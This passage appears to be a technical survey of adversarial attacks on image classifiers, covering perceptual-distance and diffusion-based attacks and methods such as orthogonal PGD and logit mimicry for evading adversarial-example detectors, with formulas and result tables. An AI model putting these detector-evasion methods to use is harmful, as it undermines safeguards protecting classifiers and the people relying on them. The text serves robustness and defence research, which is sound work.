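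| Attack | Success rate | Pixels changed | Average MAD | Success with MAD up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 99.0% | 57.7 | 2.4% |
| Square Attack, main object only | 96.0% | 34.3% | 38.7 | 22.8% |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 3.4% | 12.6 | 85.8% |

The Saliency Attack needed far more queries than the Square Attack, about 1,950 per successful image against 220. Its block-by-block search seems to lower the MAD more than the restriction to the main object does. When Dai ran the search over whole images, on a smaller set of 1,000, the average MAD was 16.4, compared with 12.9 inside the main object. Both are far below the Square Attack's 38.7 when it was restricted to the main object.

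Dai tested two detectors. Feature squeezing caught 21.2 percent of the Saliency Attack's images and 47.8 percent of the Square Attack's. A neural network that Dai trained on examples from all the attacks in the comparison caught 50.4 and 85.4 percent. Dai interprets the 50.4 percent as guesswork, which is right only if the network also rejected about half of the benign images, but Dai gives no false positive rate for either detector. If the rate was 5 percent, a detector that catches half of the adversarial images is useful. The comparison between the two attacks is still informative, because both detectors caught the smaller changes less often, and the Saliency Attack was not designed to evade either detector.

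### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Another approach keeps the usual search but measures the size of a perturbation by **colour difference**. Zhao and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look to people. Equal steps in the red, green and blue values do not look equally large. For example, people distinguish greys more finely than strongly saturated colours, so an attack that minimises the CIEDE2000 difference can make larger numerical changes in strongly saturated areas.

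*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting attack, PerC-AL, with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, PerC-AL succeeded 98.8 percent of the time. Its largest change to any value in an image averaged 0.131, about four times the 0.031 that PGD used, but its L2 distance was only 2.05, against 8.17 for PGD. An L-infinity limit of 0.031 would therefore have ruled out the attack that changed the images less in total. However, PerC-AL fooled VisionMamba, a newer type of network, only 6.5 percent of the time with its default settings.

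**Structural similarity** (SSIM) compares small windows of two images. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, give the formula as

SSIM(x, x′) = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, so an attack can add 1 − SSIM to the quantity it minimises.

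The table uses blocks of two by two pixels to show how SSIM differs from a norm. Each perturbation changes every pixel by 8 out of 255, so all of them are the same size under L0, L2 and L-infinity. The SSIM scores use the customary constants for 8-bit images, about 6.5 and 58.5.

| Original block | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 everywhere | +8 everywhere | 0.997 |
| 100 everywhere | +8 and −8 in a checkerboard | 0.48 |
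| Checkerboard of 60 and 140 | +8 on the left, −8 on the right | 0.98 |

Brightening a flat block slightly hardly affects the SSIM score, while adding grain to it cuts the score by half. Adding the same amount of grain to a block that already has strong contrast barely lowers it. An attack that uses SSIM therefore places more of its changes in textured areas, without a separate rule for finding them.

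**Learned perceptual distance** (LPIPS) compares features instead of pixels. A program feeds both images to a trained network and computes

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′))‖²,

where φₗ gives the scaled features at layer l and ⊙ multiplies each feature difference by its weight in wₗ. The weights come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. A score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS can register a change in texture that SSIM misses, but it depends on a neural network, and neural networks are exactly what adversarial examples exploit. An attack that minimises LPIPS might find changes that the network ignores and people do not. An attack's result on a score that it did not optimise is therefore better evidence.

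Detector results for perceptual attacks are scarce. Li and colleagues tested PerC-AL against purification, which cleans an input before classification, and against networks trained to resist attacks, but their main experiments include no detector. They show only that images made using colour distance score well on visual quality. Dai ran the same two detectors on TVDBA, an attack that includes SSIM in its loss. Feature squeezing caught 26.5 percent of its images and the trained network caught 61.9 percent. Both rates are higher than for the Saliency Attack and lower than for the Square Attack. The missing false positive rates limit this result too.

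### Combining and adjusting existing attacks

DASH looks for a good mixture of existing attacks. Nafi and colleagues start with ten of them, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and add the option of doing nothing. Each attack produces its own version of the image, and DASH takes a weighted average:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · Aᵢ(xⱼ₋₁).

Aᵢ is the i-th attack, j is the stage, and the weights wⱼᵢ in each stage are positive and add up to 1. The averaged image from one stage is the input to the next. If one attack raises a pixel by 7 and another lowers it by 7, equal weights cancel the two changes, while changes the attacks agree on remain. This may partly explain why the averaged image looks cleaner than many of the images produced by the individual attacks.

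DASH learns the weights by minimising

1.3 · p(y) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x′)),

where p(y) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The base attacks still have their own limits, 7/255 for those that use L-infinity, but the loss judges the final image by SSIM and not by a norm. Once learned, the weights can be reused on other images. They even worked on other models, with little loss of success or quality.

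Nafi and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each of three datasets on seven networks that had been hardened by training on adversarial examples. These are the results for one of the CIFAR-100 networks, before any compression or purification:

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 0.912 | 0.0169 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
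| DASH | 100% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |

DASH clearly beat the two newer attacks, which both draw on image generators. But it barely improved on the 2016 Carlini-Wagner attack after Nafi and colleagues had carefully tuned that attack. DASH's main advantage over Carlini-Wagner is that more of its images survive compression and purification. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner images had a higher SSIM (0.978) than the DASH images (0.965).

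Adding stages makes DASH's attack stronger but its changes more visible. With one stage, DASH fooled the CIFAR-100 network 72.9 percent of the time at an LPIPS of 0.0027. With two stages it always succeeded, but LPIPS rose to 0.0115, and with five stages LPIPS reached 0.0209.

The SSIM figures for AdvAD on ImageNet should be read with caution, because Nafi and colleagues report 0.713 and Li and colleagues report 0.998. Nafi and colleagues attacked a hardened network, which is harder to fool, but that may not explain the whole gap. AdvAD normally limits every change to 8/255, and PGD images with that limit still scored 0.883 in the tests by Li and colleagues. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for the rival attacks, so they probably allowed AdvAD larger changes.

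Dai and colleagues adjust one attack at a time. Their method, ST, leaves the attack's choice of direction alone and changes only how it takes each step. It minimises

−J(d) + λ · ‖d‖∞, subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε,

where J is the classifier's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula contains no measure of visual quality. It penalises the largest change, on the theory that the visible speckle comes from values that have reached the limit.

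The penalty is awkward to use directly, because only the largest value in d affects it. Dai and colleagues therefore rewrite it with a second set of numbers z, one for each value in the image:

λ · ‖d‖∞ = the maximum of Σᵢ dᵢzᵢ over all z with Σᵢ |zᵢ| ≤ λ.

If d is (3, −1) and λ is 2, the best choice is z = (2, 0), which gives 6, or 2 times the largest change. Splitting the allowance as (1, −1) gives only 4. This turns the problem into a contest between two variables, which optimisation theory calls primal and dual. At the default settings, the method alternates between two updates:

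dₖ₊₁ = Π(dₖ + αu − αvₖ)

vₖ₊₁ = Π₁(vₖ + β(2dₖ₊₁ − dₖ)).

The base attack supplies the direction u, and Π keeps the image within the budget. The dual variable v grows wherever the perturbation is large. The projection Π₁ keeps the sum of v's absolute values at or below λ by shrinking all its entries and setting the smallest to zero. In the next step, v therefore mainly pulls back the values that have changed most.

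Dai and colleagues applied ST to seven attacks at a budget of 16/255, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and averaged the success rate over that network and seven others. For MI-FGSM, a version of the iterative sign method that accumulates momentum, success rose from 42.9 to 44.2 percent, while LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198. For OPS, the strongest of the seven, success fell from 96.1 to 95.7 percent and LPIPS from 0.293 to 0.257. On average, LPIPS fell by 17 percent. The team chose λ separately for each attack, which probably makes the results look a little better than they are.

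The penalty is on the largest change, yet that change usually equals ε with or without ST. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values reach the limit with ST, which would explain the better quality scores. Using a smaller budget does not give the same improvement. When they ran MI-FGSM with and without ST at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, the images made with ST had better quality scores at equal success rates.

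Comparing the visibility of attacks at one fixed budget favours attacks that fail more often. At 16/255, PGD's images look cleaner than those from stronger attacks, but PGD succeeds only 32 percent of the time. The stronger attacks can reach that rate with a much smaller budget, and their images then look cleaner than PGD's.

Neither paper includes a detector in its main experiments. Both rely on quality scores, so they show at most that the changes should be harder for people to notice. There is reason to expect a detector to do well against ST. Judging from the reported signal-to-noise ratios, the typical change with MI-FGSM fell from about 11.5 to 8.6 steps out of 255, while Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector could recognise fast gradient sign images with changes of only 2 steps.

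### Borrowing from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To prepare an image x for this process, a program mixes it with random noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n.

The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the picture gradually disappears. To reverse this, a trained network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts it a little at a time. Attacks can interfere with this process in quite different ways.

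**AdvAD** uses the equations without the network. Li and colleagues add noise that they know exactly, so removing it would return the original image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, a is 0.64 and n is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1, and (1 − 0.6 · 1)/0.8 gives back 0.5. If the program subtracts noise of 0.99 instead of 1, it gets 0.5075. AdvAD makes small errors of this kind on purpose, in the direction that lowers the classifier's probability p for the correct label:

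nₜ = n − √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log(1 − p).

It calculates p from its current prediction of the finished image, and it limits each nₜ so that no value in the result differs from the original by more than 8/255. The final perturbation is the sum of 1,000 small nudges. As p approaches 0, the gradient does too, so the nudges shrink once the classifier no longer predicts the correct label, whereas PGD keeps taking steps of the same size.

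**DiffAttack** uses a trained diffusion model. It alters the latent, the compressed description of the picture that the model works on, and the model then turns the result back into an image. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDATA* that DiffAttack disturbs the model's cross-attention, which links parts of the picture to words in a text prompt. It also keeps the self-attention, which links parts of the picture to each other, consistent with the original. The image tends to look natural because the model has learned to produce natural images, but it may not match the original closely.

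The comparison by Li and colleagues shows how far apart the two approaches are. The target is again ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 0.031 | 8.17 | 0.883 | 0.0517 |
| DiffAttack | 96.6% | 0.743 | 30.51 | 0.675 | 0.1130 |
| AdvAD | 99.7% | 0.010 | 1.06 | 0.998 | 0.0005 |

Changing about half of the values by a single step out of 255 would give an L2 distance of 1.06. DiffAttack changes some values by three-quarters of the full range. Xu and colleagues class attacks without an explicit limit on the change as unrestricted. A low SSIM alone does not make such an attack a failure, since a viewer without the original may see nothing wrong. But Li and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks, including DiffAttack, left unnatural colours and textures in pictures with complex content.

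AdvAD-X, an extreme version of AdvAD, skips steps once the classifier is wrong and weakens changes outside the regions that most affect the classifier's output. It reached an L2 distance of 0.34 with a success rate of 100 percent. But many of its changes are smaller than half a pixel level, so rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase them. The attack works only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers straight to the network.

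**IDATA** follows DiffAttack in altering the latent of a trained model, in this case Stable Diffusion 2.0. Pan and colleagues first run the image 20 of 50 steps towards noise. They then split the latent into low and high frequencies with a wavelet transform, add the perturbation to the low frequencies only, and let the model remove the noise again. The loss is

−CE(x′, y) + 2 · LPIPS(x, x′),

where CE is the surrogate's classification loss for the correct label. Minimising it makes the surrogate more wrong while keeping the image perceptually close to the original. The system processes two linked copies of the image and applies the same loss to both. The link allows it to recalculate earlier steps instead of storing them, which cut peak memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

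IDATA improves modestly on DiffAttack. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its images fooled ten other networks 62.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 60.9 percent for DiffAttack, and its LPIPS was 0.133, compared with 0.137. Both success rates include photographs that the networks would have got wrong anyway, since they misclassified about 11 percent of the unaltered photographs.

Pan and colleagues found that restricting the perturbation to low frequencies lowered LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, which supports their claim that the restriction makes the perturbation less visible. They also claim that it improves transfer, but the average success rate fell from 67.3 to 65.0 percent.

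Both Li and colleagues and Pan and colleagues tested their attacks against purification and hardened networks, but their main experiments did not include a detector. Their quality scores can support only the claim that people are unlikely to notice the changes. AdvAD might well evade several of the older detectors, since Chen and colleagues found that these often missed other attacks with very slight perturbations. IDATA, however, passes the whole picture through an image generator's decoder, so a detector could look for traces of the decoder even where the perturbation itself is hard to find.

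## Optimising against a classifier and a detector together

The attacks described so far keep their changes small but don't actively try to evade a detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can search for a change that makes the classifier give the wrong label and also keeps the detector's score below the threshold. This is hard to do well because a change that helps with one goal often hurts the other.

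### "Adversarial" as an extra class

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recently published detectors. One of the simplest is the retrained network mentioned earlier. To build it, the defender makes an adversarial version of every training image, labels these versions "adversarial" as an extra class, and retrains the network on the original and adversarial images together. This network caught 98.5 percent of ordinary attacks on MNIST and gave the correct label to half of the rest.

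An attacker who knows about the extra class can treat it as one more label to avoid. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack directly on the retrained network, targeting a specific wrong digit each time, and always succeeded. The mean L2 distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, well below 3.81, the distance at which they judged that people begin to notice the change.

A similar detector leaves the classifier alone and adds a separate network that labels each image benign or adversarial. It detected ordinary attacks on MNIST with 98 percent accuracy. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G with one score per class. The N ordinary classes keep their logits Z(x)ᵢ, and the extra class gets

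G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z(x)ⱼ,

where D(x) is the detector's own logit, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "benign". Suppose the highest class logit is 5. If D is 0.2, the extra class scores 1.2 · 5 = 6 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 4 and loses to the ordinary class. An image for which G gives the target class the highest score therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector. The attack needs no other change: it uses G in place of Z.

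The multiplication keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. The constant c weighs the loss against the size of the perturbation. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c works throughout, and the attack rarely finds an adversarial image. With G, the attack succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 2.31.

Neither detector worked well on CIFAR-10, even against an attacker unaware of it, since catching 70 percent of the adversarial images meant rejecting 40 percent of the benign ones. Keeping the retrained network secret did not help much either. An attacker who trained a similar network on different MNIST data succeeded 98 percent of the time at a distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without a detector.

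### The other detectors

The table gives the outcome for all ten. Three of them use principal component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in a retrained network | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; L2 of 2.26 on MNIST |
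| Separate network that sees the image | 98% accuracy on MNIST | Always succeeds; L2 of 2.31 on MNIST |
| Separate network that sees intermediate layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evades it; L2 rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by leaving the last components unchanged |
| Classifier that sees only the first components | – | Fools it more easily than an ordinary convolutional network |
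| Principal components of hidden layers | Catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it; L2 of 3.81 on MNIST |
| Variation when parts of the network are off | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; L2 of 3.68 on MNIST |
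| Blurring before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

The detector based on the principal components of the image worked on MNIST because it picked up changes to the image's border. The border of an MNIST image is almost always black, so the last components consist mostly of border pixels, and ordinary attacks put small values there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and on them the difference between benign and adversarial images disappeared.

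To evade the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it, adding a penalty to the loss:

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0).

K is the density, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is zero once the density at the image is higher than at half of the training images, so the search stops perturbing the image to raise the density further.

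The detector that switches off random parts of the network shows how easily a poor attack can make a defence appear to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner first built a function like G, with the variation in the predictions in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60 percent of the resulting images. The loss again had no suitable c, because the variation depends on probabilities and not on logits. They then replaced the combined function with the ordinary attack loss, added up over several fixed, randomly thinned versions of the network. If every version gives the image the target label, the predictions vary too little for the detector to flag the image. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

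Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about five times the usual distortion to evade it, although they still could not see the changes. On MNIST, only this detector and kernel density raised the distortion to about the level people notice.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

The most common way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to add up two terms and minimise

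L(x′) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the target label, g is the detector's score and λ is a weight. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often goes wrong. PGD avoids having to balance distortion against misclassification, because it can clip the image back into the budget after every step. No such clipping exists for "the detector accepts this image", so adding a detector brings the balancing problem back.

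If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering a detector score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the correct label. If λ is too small, it keeps strengthening a misclassification it has already achieved while the detector still flags the image. Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste* because the attack uses up its budget on a goal it has already reached.

An example with two pixels shows how narrow the range of useful weights can be. Let the gradient of the classifier's loss be (3, 1) and that of the detector's score be (−40, 10). A small step against the weighted sum lowers both only if the detector's weight λ is between about 0.065 and 0.091. With λ = 1, the detector term outweighs the classifier term, and the step makes the classifier *more* confident of the correct label. If the detector's gradient later shrinks to (−4, 1), the range becomes about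 0.65 to 0.91. A weight that worked at the start of the search is then too small to lower the detector's score, and there may be no single value that works throughout.

Papers on new detectors still rely on joint losses. *USAD* (2026) tests its detector with PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, without weighting the two terms, so the balance between them depends on their scales. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four attacks, ranging from a single gradient step to a 100-step search, all of which optimise jointly for misclassification and evasion.

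*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) warns that when an attack combines losses, the one with the larger scale may dominate. Its detector checks whether two models that do different tasks on the same picture agree about the objects in it. Attacking only one model left an agreement score of 0.10 or less. An adaptive attack that added an agreement term to its loss raised the score to 0.52 and still ruined both models' accuracy.

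### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues replace the weighted sum with two variants of PGD that work on one goal at a time.

Each step of **Selective PGD** uses only one of the two gradients. The step lowers the classifier's loss if the classifier does not give the target label, and the detector's score if it does. Because the method never adds the gradients, there is no λ to choose and their difference in scale does not matter. But a step for one goal can undo the previous step for the other, so the search may go back and forth without making progress.

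**Orthogonal PGD** is meant to prevent this. It chooses the goal in the same way, but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other goal. Write a for the gradient of the goal it is working on and b for the other gradient. The method follows

a − (a·b / b·b) · b,

where a·b multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. Take a classifier gradient of (3, 1) and a detector gradient of (1, 1). Then a·b is 4 and b·b is 2, so the part to remove is 2 · (1, 1) = (2, 2), and (1, −1) is left. A step that lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 reduces the classifier's loss by about 0.2. The detector's score stays the same, because the two changes cancel out.

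Orthogonal PGD would also follow (1, −1) if the detector's gradient were (−1, −1). Removing the detector's component is useful in that case, because an ordinary step against (3, 1), lowering the pixels by 0.3 and 0.1, would raise the detector's score by 0.4. With (1, 1), however, the same step would lower the detector's score by 0.4 and reduce the classifier's loss by 1.0. Orthogonal PGD therefore gives up progress on both goals whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the removal leaves no direction to follow.

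Bryniarski and colleagues tested both variants with full knowledge of four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The *honeypot* defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training. Attacks tend to exploit these weaknesses, which produces features that the detector recognises.
- *Dense Layer Analysis* trains a second network on the activations inside the classifier.
- The *Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector* compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that applies a wavelet transform to the image first.
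- The *steganalysis* detector is the one by Liu and colleagues, here with the simpler SPAM features.

The first three tests used CIFAR-10 and the last one ImageNet. Every attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random. In the table, success means the classifier gives that label *and* the detector accepts the image. The first number in each pair is for a false positive rate of 5 percent, and the second is for 50 percent. The column of earlier results comes from the detectors' original evaluations.

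| Detector | Earlier result, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 | Selective, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% / 93% | 99.8% / 50.5% | 100% / 92% | 99.6% / 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% / 16.3% | 83% / 44.1% | 100% / 71.8% | 100% / 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% / 76.6% | 91.1% / 49.1% | 100% / 98.4% | 100% / 88.6% |
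| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% / 54% | – | 100% / 62% | – |

At a false positive rate of 50 percent, adversarial images with the same scores as benign ones would evade the detector half of the time. Many of the rates in the table are above 50 percent, so the detector scored the adversarial images as more normal than typical benign ones.

Neither variant is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, selective PGD succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal PGD. This may be because the two gradients often pointed in similar directions, so orthogonal PGD discarded useful steps. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to other defences.

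The result for steganalysis is weaker evidence than the other three. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector with a small neural network in place of its group of linear classifiers, and used a smooth approximation of SPAM to obtain gradients. They left out the more complex SRM features because they expected little benefit. Yet in the original tests against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the weighted SRM was far more accurate than plain SPAM. The experiment shows that an attacker can evade a detector built on SPAM, but the best steganalysis detector might be harder to evade.

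### How strongly the goals conflict

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in *A Few Large Shifts*. Part of their detector reconstructs a network's intermediate features from its final ones and checks for large errors. They computed the cosine between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering this part of the score. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. (For the gradients (3, 1) and (−40, 10) above, it is −0.84.) On 1,000 images that PGD had already altered to fool the classifier, the median cosine was −0.76, and 99.8 percent of the values were negative. On unaltered images, the median was only −0.03. So the two goals hardly conflict at the start of an attack but conflict strongly once the classifier is wrong.

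The weighted sum did better than orthogonal PGD here, even though such a conflict might seem to favour orthogonal PGD. With a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, orthogonal PGD fooled the classifier and evaded the full detector on about 66 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had classified correctly. The weighted sum did so on 77 to 79 percent, depending on λ. Yun and colleagues scale their detection score against benign images, which may be why weights between 0.25 and 1 worked so well. Testing the detector only with orthogonal PGD would have overestimated its robustness.

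Some defenders deliberately give attackers conflicting goals. The detector in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself, such as rotated ones, and accepts it only if enough of the copies have both the same label as the image and similar features. According to He and colleagues, an attack needs a large perturbation to change the labels of all the copies, but a small one to keep the features similar.

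At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the defence withstood orthogonal PGD on 88.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.01, but on only 13.8 percent with the more usual budget of 8/255. He and colleagues also counted how often the classifier's and detector's gradients conflicted. With one step size, the rate fell from about 56 percent at the smallest budget to 49 percent at the largest. They probably counted the pixels where the gradients had opposite signs. If so, two unrelated gradients would conflict about half of the time, so these rates are weak evidence of a built-in conflict.

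*KoALA* (2025) goes further, proving that under certain conditions no perturbation can satisfy both of its detector's criteria. The detector derives a label from the image's features in two ways and requires the two labels to agree. One way is sensitive to many small changes in the features and the other to a few large ones. The proof assumes a limit on how far the attack can move the features, and it covers only images that satisfy a particular inequality. For any other image, an attacker may still find a perturbation that works.

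### When one goal matters more

Both variants of PGD require the attack to evade detection. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) make evasion a secondary goal instead. In test-time adaptation, a model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. The attacker submits altered images, which the model processes in the same batch as other people's. Adjusting to this batch makes the model give a chosen label to any image with a certain trigger pattern.

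Here, *stealth* means keeping the distribution of labels for all the other images unremarkable, because a sudden surge in one label could reveal the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test the altered images against any of the detectors described earlier. They did test filters that discard images the model is unsure about, but these failed because the model was more confident about the altered images than about benign ones.

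Nguyen and Nguyen add a stealth loss that measures how much the attack changes the model's predictions for untouched images. The gradients of the stealth loss and the attack loss conflicted in 99.9 percent of steps. The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. The attacker supplied half of each batch and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Entropy drift measures how much the attack shifts the model's confidence on other images, and disagreement measures how much it changes the model's consistency between an image and a slightly modified copy. Lower values of both mean a stealthier attack.

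| How the attack combines the goals | Success rate | Entropy drift | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 87.43% | 0.245 | 20.12 |
| Plain sum of both losses | 37.65% | 0.078 | 5.81 |
| PCGrad | 38.55% | 0.153 | 10.17 |
| CAGrad | 48.66% | 0.165 | 10.96 |
| Priority-aware update | 91.03% | 0.225 | 20.19 |

PCGrad and CAGrad, two standard methods for training a model on conflicting tasks, give both goals equal priority. But an attack that fails is useless however stealthy it is. The priority-aware update therefore starts from the gradient of the attack loss and departs from it by at most half its length. The limit is tighter in the direction of the stealth gradient and tightens further as the two gradients conflict more. When the cosine between them is −0.5, for example, the limit in that direction is four times as tight. Since the departure cannot cancel the attack gradient,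 a small enough step always lowers the attack loss, unless clipping to the budget interferes. In a separate check, about 3 percent of the clipped steps failed to lower it.

Although the priority-aware update had the higher success rate, it did about as badly on entropy drift and disagreement as the attack loss alone, which ignores stealth, and far worse than the plain sum. Unlike the attack loss alone, however, it kept the distribution of labels close to normal, without clear surges. A monitor that tracked only how often each label occurs might miss the attack, but one that also tracked shifts in the model's confidence on everyone else's images would have a better chance of detecting it.

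## Imitating the internal features of benign images

An attacker can also choose target features for an image and then search for a small perturbation that produces them. The choice is limited because a network computes its logits entirely from the features in its last hidden layer. If an altered image of a panda has exactly the same last-layer features as an ordinary panda image, it also has that image's logits, and the network labels it correctly.

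A feature-space attack can evade detection by imitating another class. For example, an image of a panda with the internal features of a gibbon image should pass a detector based on kernel density. Alternatively, the attack can match only the statistics that a detector measures, such as the distance to a class average, and leave the features otherwise unconstrained.

### Copying a guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image s and a guide image g from a different class. They look for an image x that minimises

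‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(g)‖², subject to ‖x − s‖∞ < δ,

where φₖ(x) stands for the features of x at layer k. The formula contains no label. But when they matched the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, for 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 percent of the time and never the source's. The budget δ was 10 out of 255.

The altered image matches the guide much better in late layers than in early ones. In the last hidden layer, the average distance between the altered image and the guide was 12 percent of the distance between the source and the guide. When the attack targeted the second convolutional layer instead, it was 66 percent, probably because a small perturbation has passed through too few layers to grow much. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the features of an altered image, those from early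 layers looked more like the source and those from late layers more like the guide. A detector that compares layers might be able to use this mismatch.

Three tests checked whether the altered images' features looked natural. In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, 71 percent of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, the image whose features they imitated. The second test looked for outliers by fitting a normal distribution to images near the guide. The third also looked for outliers, by comparing the directions from a point to its neighbours, because all the members of a cluster lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside it. In both outlier tests, the altered images resembled benign images near the guide, whereas images from an attack that aimed only at a wrong label fitted the normal distribution poorly.

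Sabour and colleagues did not test a detector, and left open whether someone could train one to recognise their images. Comparing the attacked network's label with another network's might catch many of them, because other networks misclassified 54 percent of the images on average but usually did not give them the guide's label. The method was also unreliable on small images. Some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images needed such a large change that traces of the guide became visible.

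### Copying average logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) imitate the logits of benign images instead of their features. The attack, described in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, targets a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Noise partly undoes a fragile perturbation, so the logits of an adversarial example tend to move back towards the correct class. Roth and colleagues had reported catching 99 percent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

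Hosseini and colleagues first strengthened the detector. Their version is a small neural network that reads an image's ten logits together with the average logits of 256 noisy copies. To evade both versions, they compute two profiles for each class t from benign images that the classifier assigns to it: the average logits hₜ, and the average logits under noise h′ₜ. The attack minimises

0.25 · ‖f(x) − hₜ‖ + 0.75 · ‖f(x + n) − h′ₜ‖,

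where f gives the logits and n is random noise. Suppose that benign images labelled "cat" have average logits of 12 for cat, 5 for dog and −3 for truck. An altered image with logits of 30, 5 and −3 is a more confident cat, but it is 18 away from the profile. The attack therefore penalises excess confidence, which many ordinary attacks reward.

The table shows the share of adversarial examples caught at a false positive rate of 5 percent and a moderate noise level. All attacks used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99 percent of the time.

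| Attack loss | Original noise test | Network that reads the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, also applied to noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The Carlini-Wagner rows may overstate how well the detectors work. With κ set to 50, the loss keeps widening the target logit's lead until it reaches 50, which could be far more than a benign image's usual lead.

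A detector can learn to recognise mimicry but still miss nearly all images made to evade it. After Hosseini and colleagues retrained a detector on mimicry examples, it caught 62.7 percent of them. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, and the detection rate fell to 1.7 percent, while every image still fooled the classifier. Even after 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, it caught only 2.9 percent of new images made to evade it.

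Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which tested one small detector design with 1,000 new adversarial examples per round. The experiment does show that retraining this detector on the previous attack gave it almost no protection against an attacker who could adapt again.

### Hiding the features of medical images

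Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, ask why ordinary attacks leave such obvious traces in feature space. Take a network with two classes, 0 and 1, and an attack that wants label 1. The gradient of its loss with respect to feature zᵢ in the last hidden layer is

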